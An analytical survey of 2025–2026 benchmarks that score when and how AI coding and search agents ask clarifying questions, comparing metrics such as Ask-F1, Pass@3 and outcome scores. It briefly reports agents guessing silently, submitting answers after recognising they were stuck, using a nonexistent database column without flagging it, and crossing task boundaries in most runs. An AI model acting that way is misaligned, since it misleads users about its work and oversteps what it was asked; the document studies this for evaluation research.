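A threshold is applied more dependably when the answering model doesn't make the decision. Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer to estimate whether each answer was correct, and released only the answers above the threshold. On trivia questions, the scorer released more answers than a filter based on the original model's own confidence (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). A program can apply a threshold exactly, but the outcome still depends on how good the probabilities are. On a second set of questions, which the scorer had not been trained on, it did slightly worse than always abstaining.

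### From abstaining to asking

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short questions with one correct answer, and in every test the model could answer or abstain but could not ask for clarification. A model that doesn't abstain when abstaining forfeits points might still ask readily, because asking can lead to full marks. *AgentAbstain*, a 2026 benchmark of when agents should hold back from acting, comes a little closer to testing this. However, its judge model accepts either a clarification request or a refusal as holding back, so a high score doesn't show that an agent asked.

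The earlier calculations give exact limits on the charge m for revealing a misunderstanding, such as 0.2, above which a vague question scores higher than a candid one. An agent that only reads about the charge in its prompt is unlikely to respond that precisely. If it behaves as Moon's models did, announcing even a small charge could discourage candid questions about as much as announcing a large one.

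The size of the penalty should matter more in training, where each penalty produced a different balance between answering and abstaining. But the agent still has to try the alternatives, because a penalty or reward for asking questions is never applied if the agent guesses silently in every sampled attempt.

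## Benchmarks that score each question

Several benchmarks published in 2026 let an agent ask someone for missing information and then score its questions. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a score. It describes a benchmark that the data company Scale AI released in April. Whether a question reveals a mistaken assumption does not affect its score. Among questions that reveal one, the benchmark gives some full marks and penalizes others, depending on what they are about.

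### How HiL-Bench hides information

Trinh and colleagues started from tasks that leading models could already solve. Half are software problems from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions that the agent answers by writing a SQL database query. Trained annotators then added three to five blockers to each task. A blocker is a piece of information that they removed, made vague or contradicted so that the agent cannot do the task without asking. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 blockers.

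In 42% of blockers, information is missing. For example, one query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing specifies how short a stop must be to count as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", a region that different users define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

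Two of the seven rules for blockers matter most for revealing questions. First, the answer must not appear in any file, test or database the agent can open. If a README says that the PDF exporter is retired, the choice of exporter cannot be a blocker. Second, the agent must not be able to guess the answer, so the annotators rejected blockers with conventional answers, such as port 8080. Under these rules, a false belief about a blocker's answer is never an avoidable mistake. The team also required that reference models pass each task at most 5% of the time when they could not ask questions, and that at least one model come close to 90% when given all the answers.

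Agents discover most blockers only as they work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the SQL blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and someone to ask.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the task's blockers and a list of sample phrasings. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Overly broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers several blockers gets the missing fact for only one.

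These fixed replies make scores easier to reproduce than improvised replies from a simulated user would. According to human labels, 97% of the questions the judge model accepted were relevant, but it rejected 9% of the relevant ones. Trinh and colleagues consider rejecting a relevant question worse than accepting an irrelevant one, and they added sample phrasings to the tasks where the judge rejected too many relevant questions.

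### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

The question score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. Trinh and colleagues chose it to stop agents from spamming the user with questions, since an agent could reach high recall by asking about everything. In their example, an agent asks 50 questions in a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

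If each on-target question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to 2h/(n + b), where h is the number of blockers resolved, n the number of questions and b the total number of blockers. The averages at launch closely fit this assumption. On SQL tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per task, of which about 2.4 were on target, and resolved about 2.4 blockers.

### Results at launch

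The table gives the launch results in percent. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Pass@3, all facts given | Pass@3, must ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 55.3 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 54.3 | 22.7 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 59.2 | 44.5 |
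| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 56.5 | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 29.9 |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask for the missing facts than when it received them at the start. The drop is large partly because an agent passes a task only if it resolves every blocker. An agent that resolves three of four blockers still fails, even though most of its questions were good.

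The two scores can also rank models differently. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest pass rate. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In Trinh and colleagues' combined results for ten models, the ranking by Pass@3 has a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by recall, 0.84 with the ranking by Ask-F1 and −0.22 with the ranking by precision. Ten models are too few for exact conclusions, but off-target questions evidently did little to stop these agents from finishing, so precision mainly measures how much of the user's time an agent wastes.

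### Three ways to fail

Trinh and colleagues had a judge model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. Its labels were highly consistent when it repeated the work (a kappa of 0.93), but the check against human judgment was a review of random samples. The resulting profiles of failure causes are therefore more useful as descriptions than as measurements.

The two GPT models' reasoning failures on SQL tasks came mostly from wrong beliefs. With the ask_human tool available, the judge attributed 79% of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures and 84% of GPT-5.4's to this cause. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find places with "stable economic conditions". According to the documentation, the economic_resilience column did not exist in the live database, but the agent used it anyway without flagging the guess. Because these models rarely noticed that they were missing information, the tool barely changed how they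 failed.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the post that announced the benchmark, reports that in 45% of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That class contained only 20 SQL runs, in which Claude had no way to ask questions. The pattern persisted when Claude had a tool for asking (40%, again out of 20 runs), but samples this small are weak evidence for it.

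On SQL tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked overly broad questions, averaging 6.6 per task, of which about four were marked irrelevant. In the simple model of incentives, a penalty for revealing mistakes could push an agent towards vague questions. HiL-Bench largely removes that option by returning nothing for a broad question, but the agent can still avoid exposing its assumption by not asking at all.

### What the leaderboard measures

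The scores have since risen substantially. On Scale Labs' current *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33, Grok 4.7 with 76.00 and Muse Ember 1.0 with 74.00. All four models' margins of error, between 4 and 5 points, overlap.

The ranking almost certainly uses Pass@3, although Scale Labs also reports Ask-F1. Most of the scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), which would be rare with Ask-F1. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) also quotes Pass@3 when summarizing agents' performance on the benchmark. The older models provide the strongest evidence, since the weakest of them have leaderboard scores close to their Pass@3 in the original paper and far below their Ask-F1.

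| Model | Leaderboard score | Pass@3 in the paper | Ask-F1 in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.33 | 4 | 28 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.33 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 | 9 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.67 | 15 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.33 | 20 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 | 24 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.67 | 29 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.67 | 27 | 42 |

The last four models now score 11 to 15 points higher than they did before, so the runs or the scoring have probably changed. Comparing today's best score of 80% with Claude Opus 4.6's 24% at launch would therefore exaggerate the progress. On the current leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6, which is still a large gain in a few months. The launch models scored roughly 80% when they received every fact at the start.

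A Pass@3 near 80% means the agent found all the blockers in at least one run of most tasks. It doesn't measure how many questions the agent needed, because off-target questions don't lower the score unless the agent runs out of steps. The ranking is therefore based on the finished work, even though the benchmark is best known for scoring questions.

### What happens to a revealing question

Suppose both exporters in the invoice example are in use, the files don't show which one the user means, and the annotators have registered that choice as a blocker. The agent asks, "I assume you mean the PDF exporter, is that right?" The question targets the blocker, so the tool returns the answer, which is the CSV exporter. The agent gets full credit, the same as for a neutral "Which exporter do you mean?", even though it assumed the wrong exporter.

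"Should the discount go above or below the total on the PDF?" is harder to classify. The judge model might mark it irrelevant because it is about placement. But under the rules, a partly overlapping question counts if a helpful person would naturally give the missing fact in reply, and here that person would say, "I meant the CSV." The outcome depends on whether the judge model considers the question's assumption as well as its topic.

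When the line about the retired exporter is back in the README, the choice is no longer a blocker, so a question about it counts as off target. The agent loses precision and learns nothing, because it can't infer from "irrelevant question" that the PDF is the wrong place, which a real user could have explained in a few words. It may conclude that the placement is unimportant and edit the retired exporter.

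The next table applies Ask-F1 to a task with four blockers.

| The agent's questions | Ask-F1 | Can the work pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Four on target | 1.00 | Yes |
| Four on target, two off target | 0.80 | Yes |
| Three on target | 0.86 | No |
| Three on target, two off target | 0.67 | No |

An agent that resolves all four blockers but also asks two off-target questions scores 0.80. If it doesn't ask those two questions, it scores 1.00, whether the assumptions behind them are true or false. An agent that leaves a blocker unresolved, and so cannot finish the task correctly, scores 0.86, which is higher than the score of the agent that resolved all four and asked the two extra questions.

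None of these scores depends on whether a mistake was avoidable. Off-target questions include those that the README answers, sensible questions about preferences that the annotators never registered, and valid questions that the judge model wrongly rejected. Claude's precision of 54% on SQL tasks therefore does not mean that the other 46% of its questions came from misunderstandings. To find out how many did, an evaluator would have to check each one against the files.

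Ask-F1 discourages doubtful questions more strongly when the agent is already scoring well. Suppose an extra question has a chance r of resolving another blocker. The expected score changes from 2h/(n + b) to 2(h + r)/(n + b + 1), which is an improvement only if r is greater than h/(n + b), half the current score. Trinh and colleagues calculate Ask-F1 over all the tasks in a domain, so GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 22% on SQL, would have gained from any question with more than an 11% chance of resolving another blocker. More than half of the questions it did ask were on target, so the precision term gave it no reason to ask so few.

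For an agent with a score of 90%, the required chance is 45%. Better agents therefore risk losing more of their score when they voice a doubtful assumption that probably doesn't concern a blocker. This matters most if developers train on the score or, as Trinh and colleagues did, on a reward derived from it.

### Counting turns

*ClarEval* scores an agent on what it finds out and how soon. It blurs each of 750 short programming problems in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one, such as "sort" with "organize". One measure, key question coverage, is the share of the essential points about the user's intent that the agent's questions touch. Another, missing premises recall, is the share of missing technical details that the agent recovers. A third, average turns to clarify, is the average number of exchanges the agent takes to recover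 them.

The formula for coverage contains no penalty for extra questions, although the paper presents the measure as discouraging them. Extra questions can lower a score only by adding turns. A combined score called efficiency-adjusted recall gives a detail full credit if the agent recovers it in its first message, 0.63 in its second and 0.5 in its third. The table shows three of the eleven agents tested, all of them now old.

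| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turns | Efficiency-adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 | 0.37 |

GPT5-Coder did best partly because it put several questions into one message. Under this scoring, a question based on a misunderstanding lowers the score only if the agent sends it separately from the useful questions, because that delays them.

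One of the paper's examples of good practice is a question that openly states a correct assumption: "By 'organize', do you mean sorting the list?" Suppose the agent had instead asked whether "organize" meant grouping the items. The simulated user is a fixed script that looks for expected topics in the question. If it finds none, it replies that it has no specific requirements and that the agent should follow standard best practices. To an agent that wrongly believes it should group the items, that reply sounds like permission to go ahead. HiL-Bench's reply, "irrelevant question", at least doesn't suggest approval.

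Fallback replies are common. To validate the script, a language model reclassified 200 turns from the logs of GPT5-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1, and it agreed with the script on 96.5% of them. The script classified 114 of the 200 as missing every expected topic, which triggers the fallback reply. The language model used one category for all misses, whether the question was irrelevant, too vague or based on invented constraints. Separate counts would have shown how often good agents ask questions that rest on a false belief.

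### Separating what the agent could have inferred

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) comes closer to penalizing avoidable questions. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone for a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and can read a log of 3,051 of Jordan's past actions. The 130 tasks deliberately leave out two kinds of detail. The agent can work out inferable details, such as Jordan's usual restaurant, from the log, but it has to ask a simulated user for ask-only details, such as the size of tonight's party.

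Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent obtains by asking. Precision is the share of its requests that cover a new ask-only detail. Repeated requests, irrelevant requests, and requests for something the log already shows therefore lower precision. The benchmark uses separate criteria to score the finished work, including whether each choice matches what Jordan wanted.

This arrangement handles revealing questions better than HiL-Bench does, because the precision and task scores together distinguish a revealing question from a silent wrong guess. In one task, Jordan asks the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout". Jordan used to run in the mornings but switched to cycling about a month ago, and an agent that Ning and colleagues observed started recording a run. If it had asked, "Shall I start recording your run?", its precision would have fallen, because the log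 contained the answer. But the simulated user replies in character and could have said that it was a ride, and the agent would then have passed the task. The agent guessed without asking, so its precision was unaffected but it failed the task.

The penalty still depends on the topic of the question, not on the false belief. A neutral question from the agent, such as "What is my usual workout for you to record?", would sound odd to a user, but it would be penalized as much as the question about the run. If the agent voices a false belief about an ask-only detail, it isn't penalized at all. In another task, Jordan wants a ride "with friends", and the agent silently assumes a group of at most four when there are five. An agent that asked "A car for four?" would have earned full credit for seeking the group size.

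Ning and colleagues found that the seven agents asked very little, each sending the user between 11 and 46 messages over all 130 tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of whole tasks, and obtained 44% of the details it could get only by asking. Precision ranged from 60% to 77%, but these figures are based on few questions.

The team then told two of the agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting.

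| Agent and condition | Tasks passed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asks when it chooses | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to ask first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asks when it chooses | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, told to ask first | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

Both agents finished more tasks but also asked more unnecessary questions. An evaluator who looked only at precision would have concluded that the agents had become worse. Under Ask-F1, which combines the two measures, Sonnet 5's score would rise from 0.36 to 0.57, so the benefit outweighs the extra questions under that formula too.

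Access to more of Jordan's history had the opposite effect. Agents asked fewer questions, and their precision rose because they stopped asking for things the log contained. But Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it, because more background made the agent less likely to ask for what only Jordan knew. Precision alone would not have shown this decline.

The scoring works because every missing detail clearly belongs to one kind or the other. Where the evidence in the log was weak or mixed, human reviewers changed the data until it supported a clear preference. An evaluator working with a real project could not do this. Human annotators and the judge model agreed well on the number of unnecessary requests (a kappa of 0.82), so such grading is practical once someone has settled which details the agent could have inferred.

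### Users who don't correct the mistake

All three benchmarks rely on replies that follow fixed rules or instructions, but people are less dependable. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, collected 79 sessions in which 19 people held facts that an agent needed for planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. When the agent presented an incorrect plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

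A finished plan, like a question, exposes the agent's mistake to the user. If people overlook mistaken assumptions in questions about as often as they do in plans, a simulated user that nearly always supplies the correction will make questions that reveal them seem more useful than they are. HiL-Bench can understate the value of these questions, since its tool offers no correction when the mistake lies outside the registered blockers. Zhou used the human sessions to build a simulated user whose replies are closer to the ones people gave.

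Zhou's benchmark also counts a hidden fact as useful only if a program calculates that it would change the best plan. The tasks include similarly worded facts that would not change it. Four frontier models uncovered the facts that mattered (39% to 52%) only slightly more often than those that didn't (32% to 41%).

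## Benchmarks that score the work after the question

An evaluator can avoid judging questions by letting the agent ask anything and grading only what it delivers. A misunderstanding doesn't affect the grade if the user corrects it in time, but the agent fails the task if it acts on it. In the simple model of incentives, this sets both the charge m and the cost of a question c to zero. A candid question then beats a silent guess whenever the assumption might be false, and it beats a vague question as long as it gets more errors corrected.

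### What answers are worth to a coding agent

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an agent's work improves when it can ask questions. It uses the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had checked for clear descriptions. GPT-4o rewrote each description as a summary that left out most of the detail. Each model worked under three conditions. In the full condition, it received the original description. In the hidden condition, it received only the summary and could not ask questions. In the interaction condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, who had the original description and knew which files needed changing. Work was scored as pass or fail with the usual software tests.

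All six models solved more problems with interaction than without it, with relative gains of up to 74%. For example, going from 20 problems solved in 100 to 35 would be a relative gain of 75%. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, came closest to its own score in the full condition, at 89% of it. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, reached 54% of its own.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents in this experiment to ask questions because the models otherwise started work without asking on most problems. In a separate experiment, they made questions optional and gave each agent either the original description or the summary. The table shows how often four of the models made the wrong choice about whether to ask in the first three turns.

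| Model | Didn't ask when details were missing, neutral prompt | Didn't ask when details were missing, strong encouragement | Asked needlessly, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If questions had been optional in the main experiment, most of these models' outcome scores would mainly have measured how well they work without asking.

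In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask. They used a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed. One agent read the record of the work so far and looked for missing information, while another edited the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, this two-agent system solved 69.40% of the problems, while a single agent that could also ask solved 61.20%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the research for users of Codex, reports that an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.80% and an agent with the full description solved 70.40%.

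The summary's percentages also show where the questions helped. The two-agent system asked about 344 of the 500 problems and solved 227 of those. By subtraction, the agent that couldn't ask solved 153 of the same 344. On the other 156 problems, where the two-agent system didn't ask, it solved 120 and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121. So the system mostly asked where asking helped, and an evaluator can see this from the number of problems solved, without reading the questions.

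*CONTRA* (2026), a newer test published in October, reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions. It compares several ways of deciding what to ask, using GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller GPT-5-mini. This less favourable result is compatible with the earlier one, because *CONTRA* uses a different benchmark and scores the questions themselves, and an agent can miss a question and still finish the work.

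### How much a missing detail matters

How much an outcome score penalizes a false assumption depends on what happens when the agent acts on it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) estimates this by experiment. A language model divides a clearly written task into pieces of information and removes one or two of them. Agents then attempt the shortened task several times, and the team records which of the task's checks each attempt passed.

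If every attempt fails, the team calls the missing detail outcome-critical. If some attempts succeed and the results vary, the detail is divergent. If every attempt ends in the same success, it is benign. Sometimes every attempt fails in the same way because the shorter request is a different task. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users. A judge model looks for such cases, and the team discards them.

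The finished benchmark has 285 shortened tasks drawn from three existing benchmarks. The missing detail is outcome-critical in 121 tasks, divergent in 94 and benign in 70. The table covers tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. It gives the share of tasks that each of two models from late 2025 passed at least once in three attempts.

| Missing detail | Claude Opus 4.5, no questions | Claude Opus 4.5, can ask | GPT-5.2, no questions | GPT-5.2, can ask |
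|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | 14% | 70% | 14% | 76% |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | 73% | 77% | 53% | 63% |
| Benign (20 tasks) | 90% | 100% | 95% | 85% |

Nearly all the benefit of asking comes from the outcome-critical details. These trials give a rough estimate of p, the chance in the simple model that an assumption is right. It is near 0 for outcome-critical details, where a question can prevent the task from failing, and near 1 for benign details, where a question gains almost nothing.

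An evaluator could apply the same procedure to revealing questions. Suppose ten agents attempt the invoice task with nobody to ask. If all ten edit the PDF exporter, an agent that asked about the PDF prevented a failure. If all ten find the line in the README and edit the CSV exporter, the information was available, and the agent that asked about the PDF probably made an avoidable mistake. That inference can fail when the ten agents share a habit of choosing CSV.

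The labels also depend on which agents run the trials and how many times. A task is outcome-critical if every trial failed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 later passed 45% of the outcome-critical tasks from SWE-Bench Pro without asking any questions. A stronger agent may find a detail that the trial agents missed, so evaluators would need to repeat the trials as models improve.

The way a detail is removed also affects how often agents succeed. On office tasks from the benchmark TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of the shortened versions when Pu and colleagues deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with vague words, such as "the file" instead of a file name. They suggest that an obvious gap can prompt an agent to ask, while vague wording often leads it to confidently assume something false.

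### False beliefs that come from the user

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) combines an outcome score with a record of what the model settled before it answered. Its benchmark, AskBench, turns ordinary exam questions into short conversations. Each conversation has a list of checkpoints that the model must resolve before it gives a final answer. A judge model plays the user, classifies each of the tested model's messages as a question or an answer, and grades the result. The tested model normally has three turns and must answer by the last.

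AskBench has two types of task, with 400 conversations of each. In AskMind, the prompt omits information from the original question. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, while the altered version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. The checkpoints are the missing facts, and the simulated user reveals only what the model asks for. In AskOverconfidence, the prompt keeps all the original facts, but the user confidently adds false claims, and the model must correct every one. In one physics problem about particles reaching a detector, the user asserts that path length doesn't affect how many survive.

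Of two 2025 models tested on AskOverconfidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84% of the problems correctly, and in 75% of the problems it corrected every false claim before answering. GPT-4.1 scored 73% and 60%. These are good results for noticing a user's mistakes, but they don't show that a model exposes its own. The model can correct the physics claim by comparing a sentence in front of it with what it knows, whereas a revealing question rests on a false belief that the model itself holds and hasn't noticed. Testing for such questions would require tasks that reliably mislead the model, perhaps through an outdated README, and a user who knows the truth.

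The rules of the conversation can also affect a model's score more than the skill being tested. In a stricter version of AskOverconfidence, the model must use its first turn only to clarify and its second only to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered on the first turn in 387 of 400 cases, and its accuracy fell to 1%. In 73.5% of its answers, it still corrected every false claim. A user who wanted the right answer quickly might have preferred an immediate answer.

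### When later steps depend on earlier ones

A false assumption does more damage in a long task, where later work builds on it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies this in multi-step web searches. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions with 463 ambiguous points. Some of these points are descriptions that fit several people or works, some leave open which version or ranking the user means, and 27% are false statements by the user. If the agent picks the wrong film at one step and the next step asks about its director, the final answer can be wrong even if the agent does every later search well.

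TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that agents got 93.4% of these points right when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed directly, and 51.9% when they kept searching and then guessed. The agents chose when to ask, so differences in difficulty between the points may explain part of the gap. As a rough illustration of how errors compound, if a question had three ambiguous points and success at each were independent, an agent that always asked would get all three right 81% of the time, compared with 18% for one that always guessed directly.

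In June 2026, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of whole questions correctly, well below 81%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8% correctly. Both models asked for clarification less than once per question on average. When the prompt warned that the question might be ambiguous, average accuracy across ten models rose from 28.6% to 33.7%.

In software work, a user can often catch a false assumption later by looking at the code. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026) has 75 tasks built around that kind of exchange. A simulated user opens with a short, vague request, inspects the agent's files, and introduces further requirements one at a time. The team modelled this user on the terse experts who care about exact details, a common type in records of real sessions. The original tests then grade the final code. The table compares the share of tasks solved this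 way with the share solved when the agent receives every requirement at the start.

| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements revealed by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two strongest models lost about half their successes. With only 75 tasks, the figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 in the second column runs from 20% to 34%), but a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. Late corrections also add work. GPT 5.5 averaged 109 steps and $2.78 per attempt without the user, and 425 steps and $9.84 with the user. An outcome score doesn't count the extra steps or cost, so an agent that asks early and one that rebuilds its code after three complaints can receive the same score.

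The grade also depends on the simulated user. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did. Raghavendra and colleagues observe that GPT 5.5 inspected the agent's work much more often and gave more detailed criticism. *SWE-Journey* (October 2026), a benchmark of longer coding tasks, uses four types of user drawn from real interactions, so its results should depend less on any one type.

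### Lucky guesses

An outcome score gives the same grade to an agent that guesses correctly and one that asks to make sure. Trinh and colleagues make this point in explaining why HiL-Bench scores questions. If half of all users want the CSV exporter edited, an agent that always edits it without reading or asking passes half the time, and each pass looks like understanding.

The AskMind results suggest how common unexplained successes can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of those problems correctly, but it obtained all the missing information first in only 12.4% of them. It answered at least 44% of the problems correctly while still missing some information. Accuracy alone can't show whether the missing details didn't affect the answer, were easy to infer from the rest of the problem, or were guessed by luck.

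Memory can have the same effect. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details of a software problem from what it already knew, which may have inflated its score in the hidden condition. The problems are public, so a model may have seen them in training, but it would not have seen a company's private invoice project.

A correct result can also hide harm done along the way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026) tested five combinations of models and coding tools on requests with missing details. The agents mostly guessed instead of failing, and they crossed at least one boundary on what they should do in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs. The paper concludes that scores based on completion can overstate how safely agents work alone. In principle, an evaluator can count such damage as part of the outcome, but the tests must then check more than the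 requested file.

One remedy is to write tasks in pairs. Both versions of the invoice task would contain the same request, but the user would want the CSV exporter in one and the PDF exporter in the other. An agent that makes the same guess each time passes only one version, while an agent that asks passes both. If the README shows which exporter the user wants, the evaluator can change it to match each version, so that an agent that reads it also passes both. Requiring the agent to pass both versions removes most of the reward for lucky guesses and still avoids grading the questions.

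### The user's time

When a benchmark doesn't penalize questions, the agent has no reason to limit them. Edwards and Schuster's two-agent system solved 69.40% of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and exactly the same share with Kimi K2.6, but Claude asked about 1,050 questions in total and Kimi about 3,800. The solve rate leaves out this difference, which would matter to a developer who had to answer the questions.

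Some of the extra questions may be avoidable and still raise the score. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user could tell an agent which files to change, which the agent could have found in the project. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the problems where it got this information and 37.9% of the rest. DeepSeek-v2 solved 13.2% and 4.6%. The two groups of problems may have differed in other ways, and the gap was small or reversed for the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. Still, an outcome score would encourage a weak agent to ask the user instead of searching.

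Pu and colleagues address this by dividing the improvement in results by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask questions raised the pass rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but Claude gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07. But an agent can raise this ratio by asking only the most valuable question and leaving other gaps open.

They also varied what the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and the share of checks it passed rose by 25.6 points compared with not asking. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Asking about half as many questions therefore reduced the gain by about 9 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on the user, and Pu and colleagues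 did not assign a value to the user's time.

*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, reports the pass rate and the average number of times the user had to correct the agent. Its 109 tasks come from recorded coding sessions, and stronger agents generally succeeded more often with fewer interventions. The number of corrections reflects the user's effort, which the pass rate leaves out. To score questions that reveal a mistaken assumption, however, an evaluator should count corrections that answer a question separately from those that follow a wrong edit. The user might type "I meant the CSV" in either case, but after a wrong edit the user also had to find the mistake.

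### Good questions followed by failed work

An agent can ask the right question, learn that the user wants the CSV, and then write a faulty export. Its outcome score is zero, the same as if it had edited the PDF exporter.

GPT 5.5 labeled the causes of 287 failed attempts at Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark, giving some attempts several labels. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations and bad assumptions together made up about 14%. Another 12% marked requirements that the simulated user had never revealed, which is a fault in the test rather than the agent. A low score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent misunderstands its users.

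DiscoBench shows a similar gap between good questions and final results. When its prompt included a warning about ambiguity, Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification nearly twice as often and got 61.6% of the intermediate steps right, up from 57.0%. But its accuracy on whole questions slipped from 39.8% to 38.9%, so a score based only on final answers would show no benefit from the extra clarification.

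Averaged over many tasks, a useful question still raises the score, because work based on the right assumption passes more often. But the gain shrinks as the rest of the task gets harder. Suppose an agent with the right assumption completes the work correctly with probability s, wrong work scores zero, and asking a question deducts c from the score. An agent that guesses silently, and is right with probability p, scores sp on average. An agent that asks scores s − c on average, so asking scores higher when s(1 − p) > c. With c at 0.05, the agent should stop asking at 95% confidence when s is 1, and at 90% when s is 0.5, which is close to the best models' success rate in the first column of the coding table. When c is zero, the agent should still ask, but with s at 0.5, half of its successful questions are followed by failed work, so an evaluator needs more runs to see that asking helped.

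Raghavendra and colleagues avoid some of this noise by measuring understanding separately. They break each task into 6 to 18 goals, and a judge model checks which of them appear in the agent's first plan and in each later version of the code. On one task, GPT 5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19, though both models got the same short request. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 eventually addressed more than 90% of the goals on average but failed about three quarters of the tasks. The plan scores are probably somewhat too high, because the judge model graded plans more leniently than code.

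## Training that rewards questions

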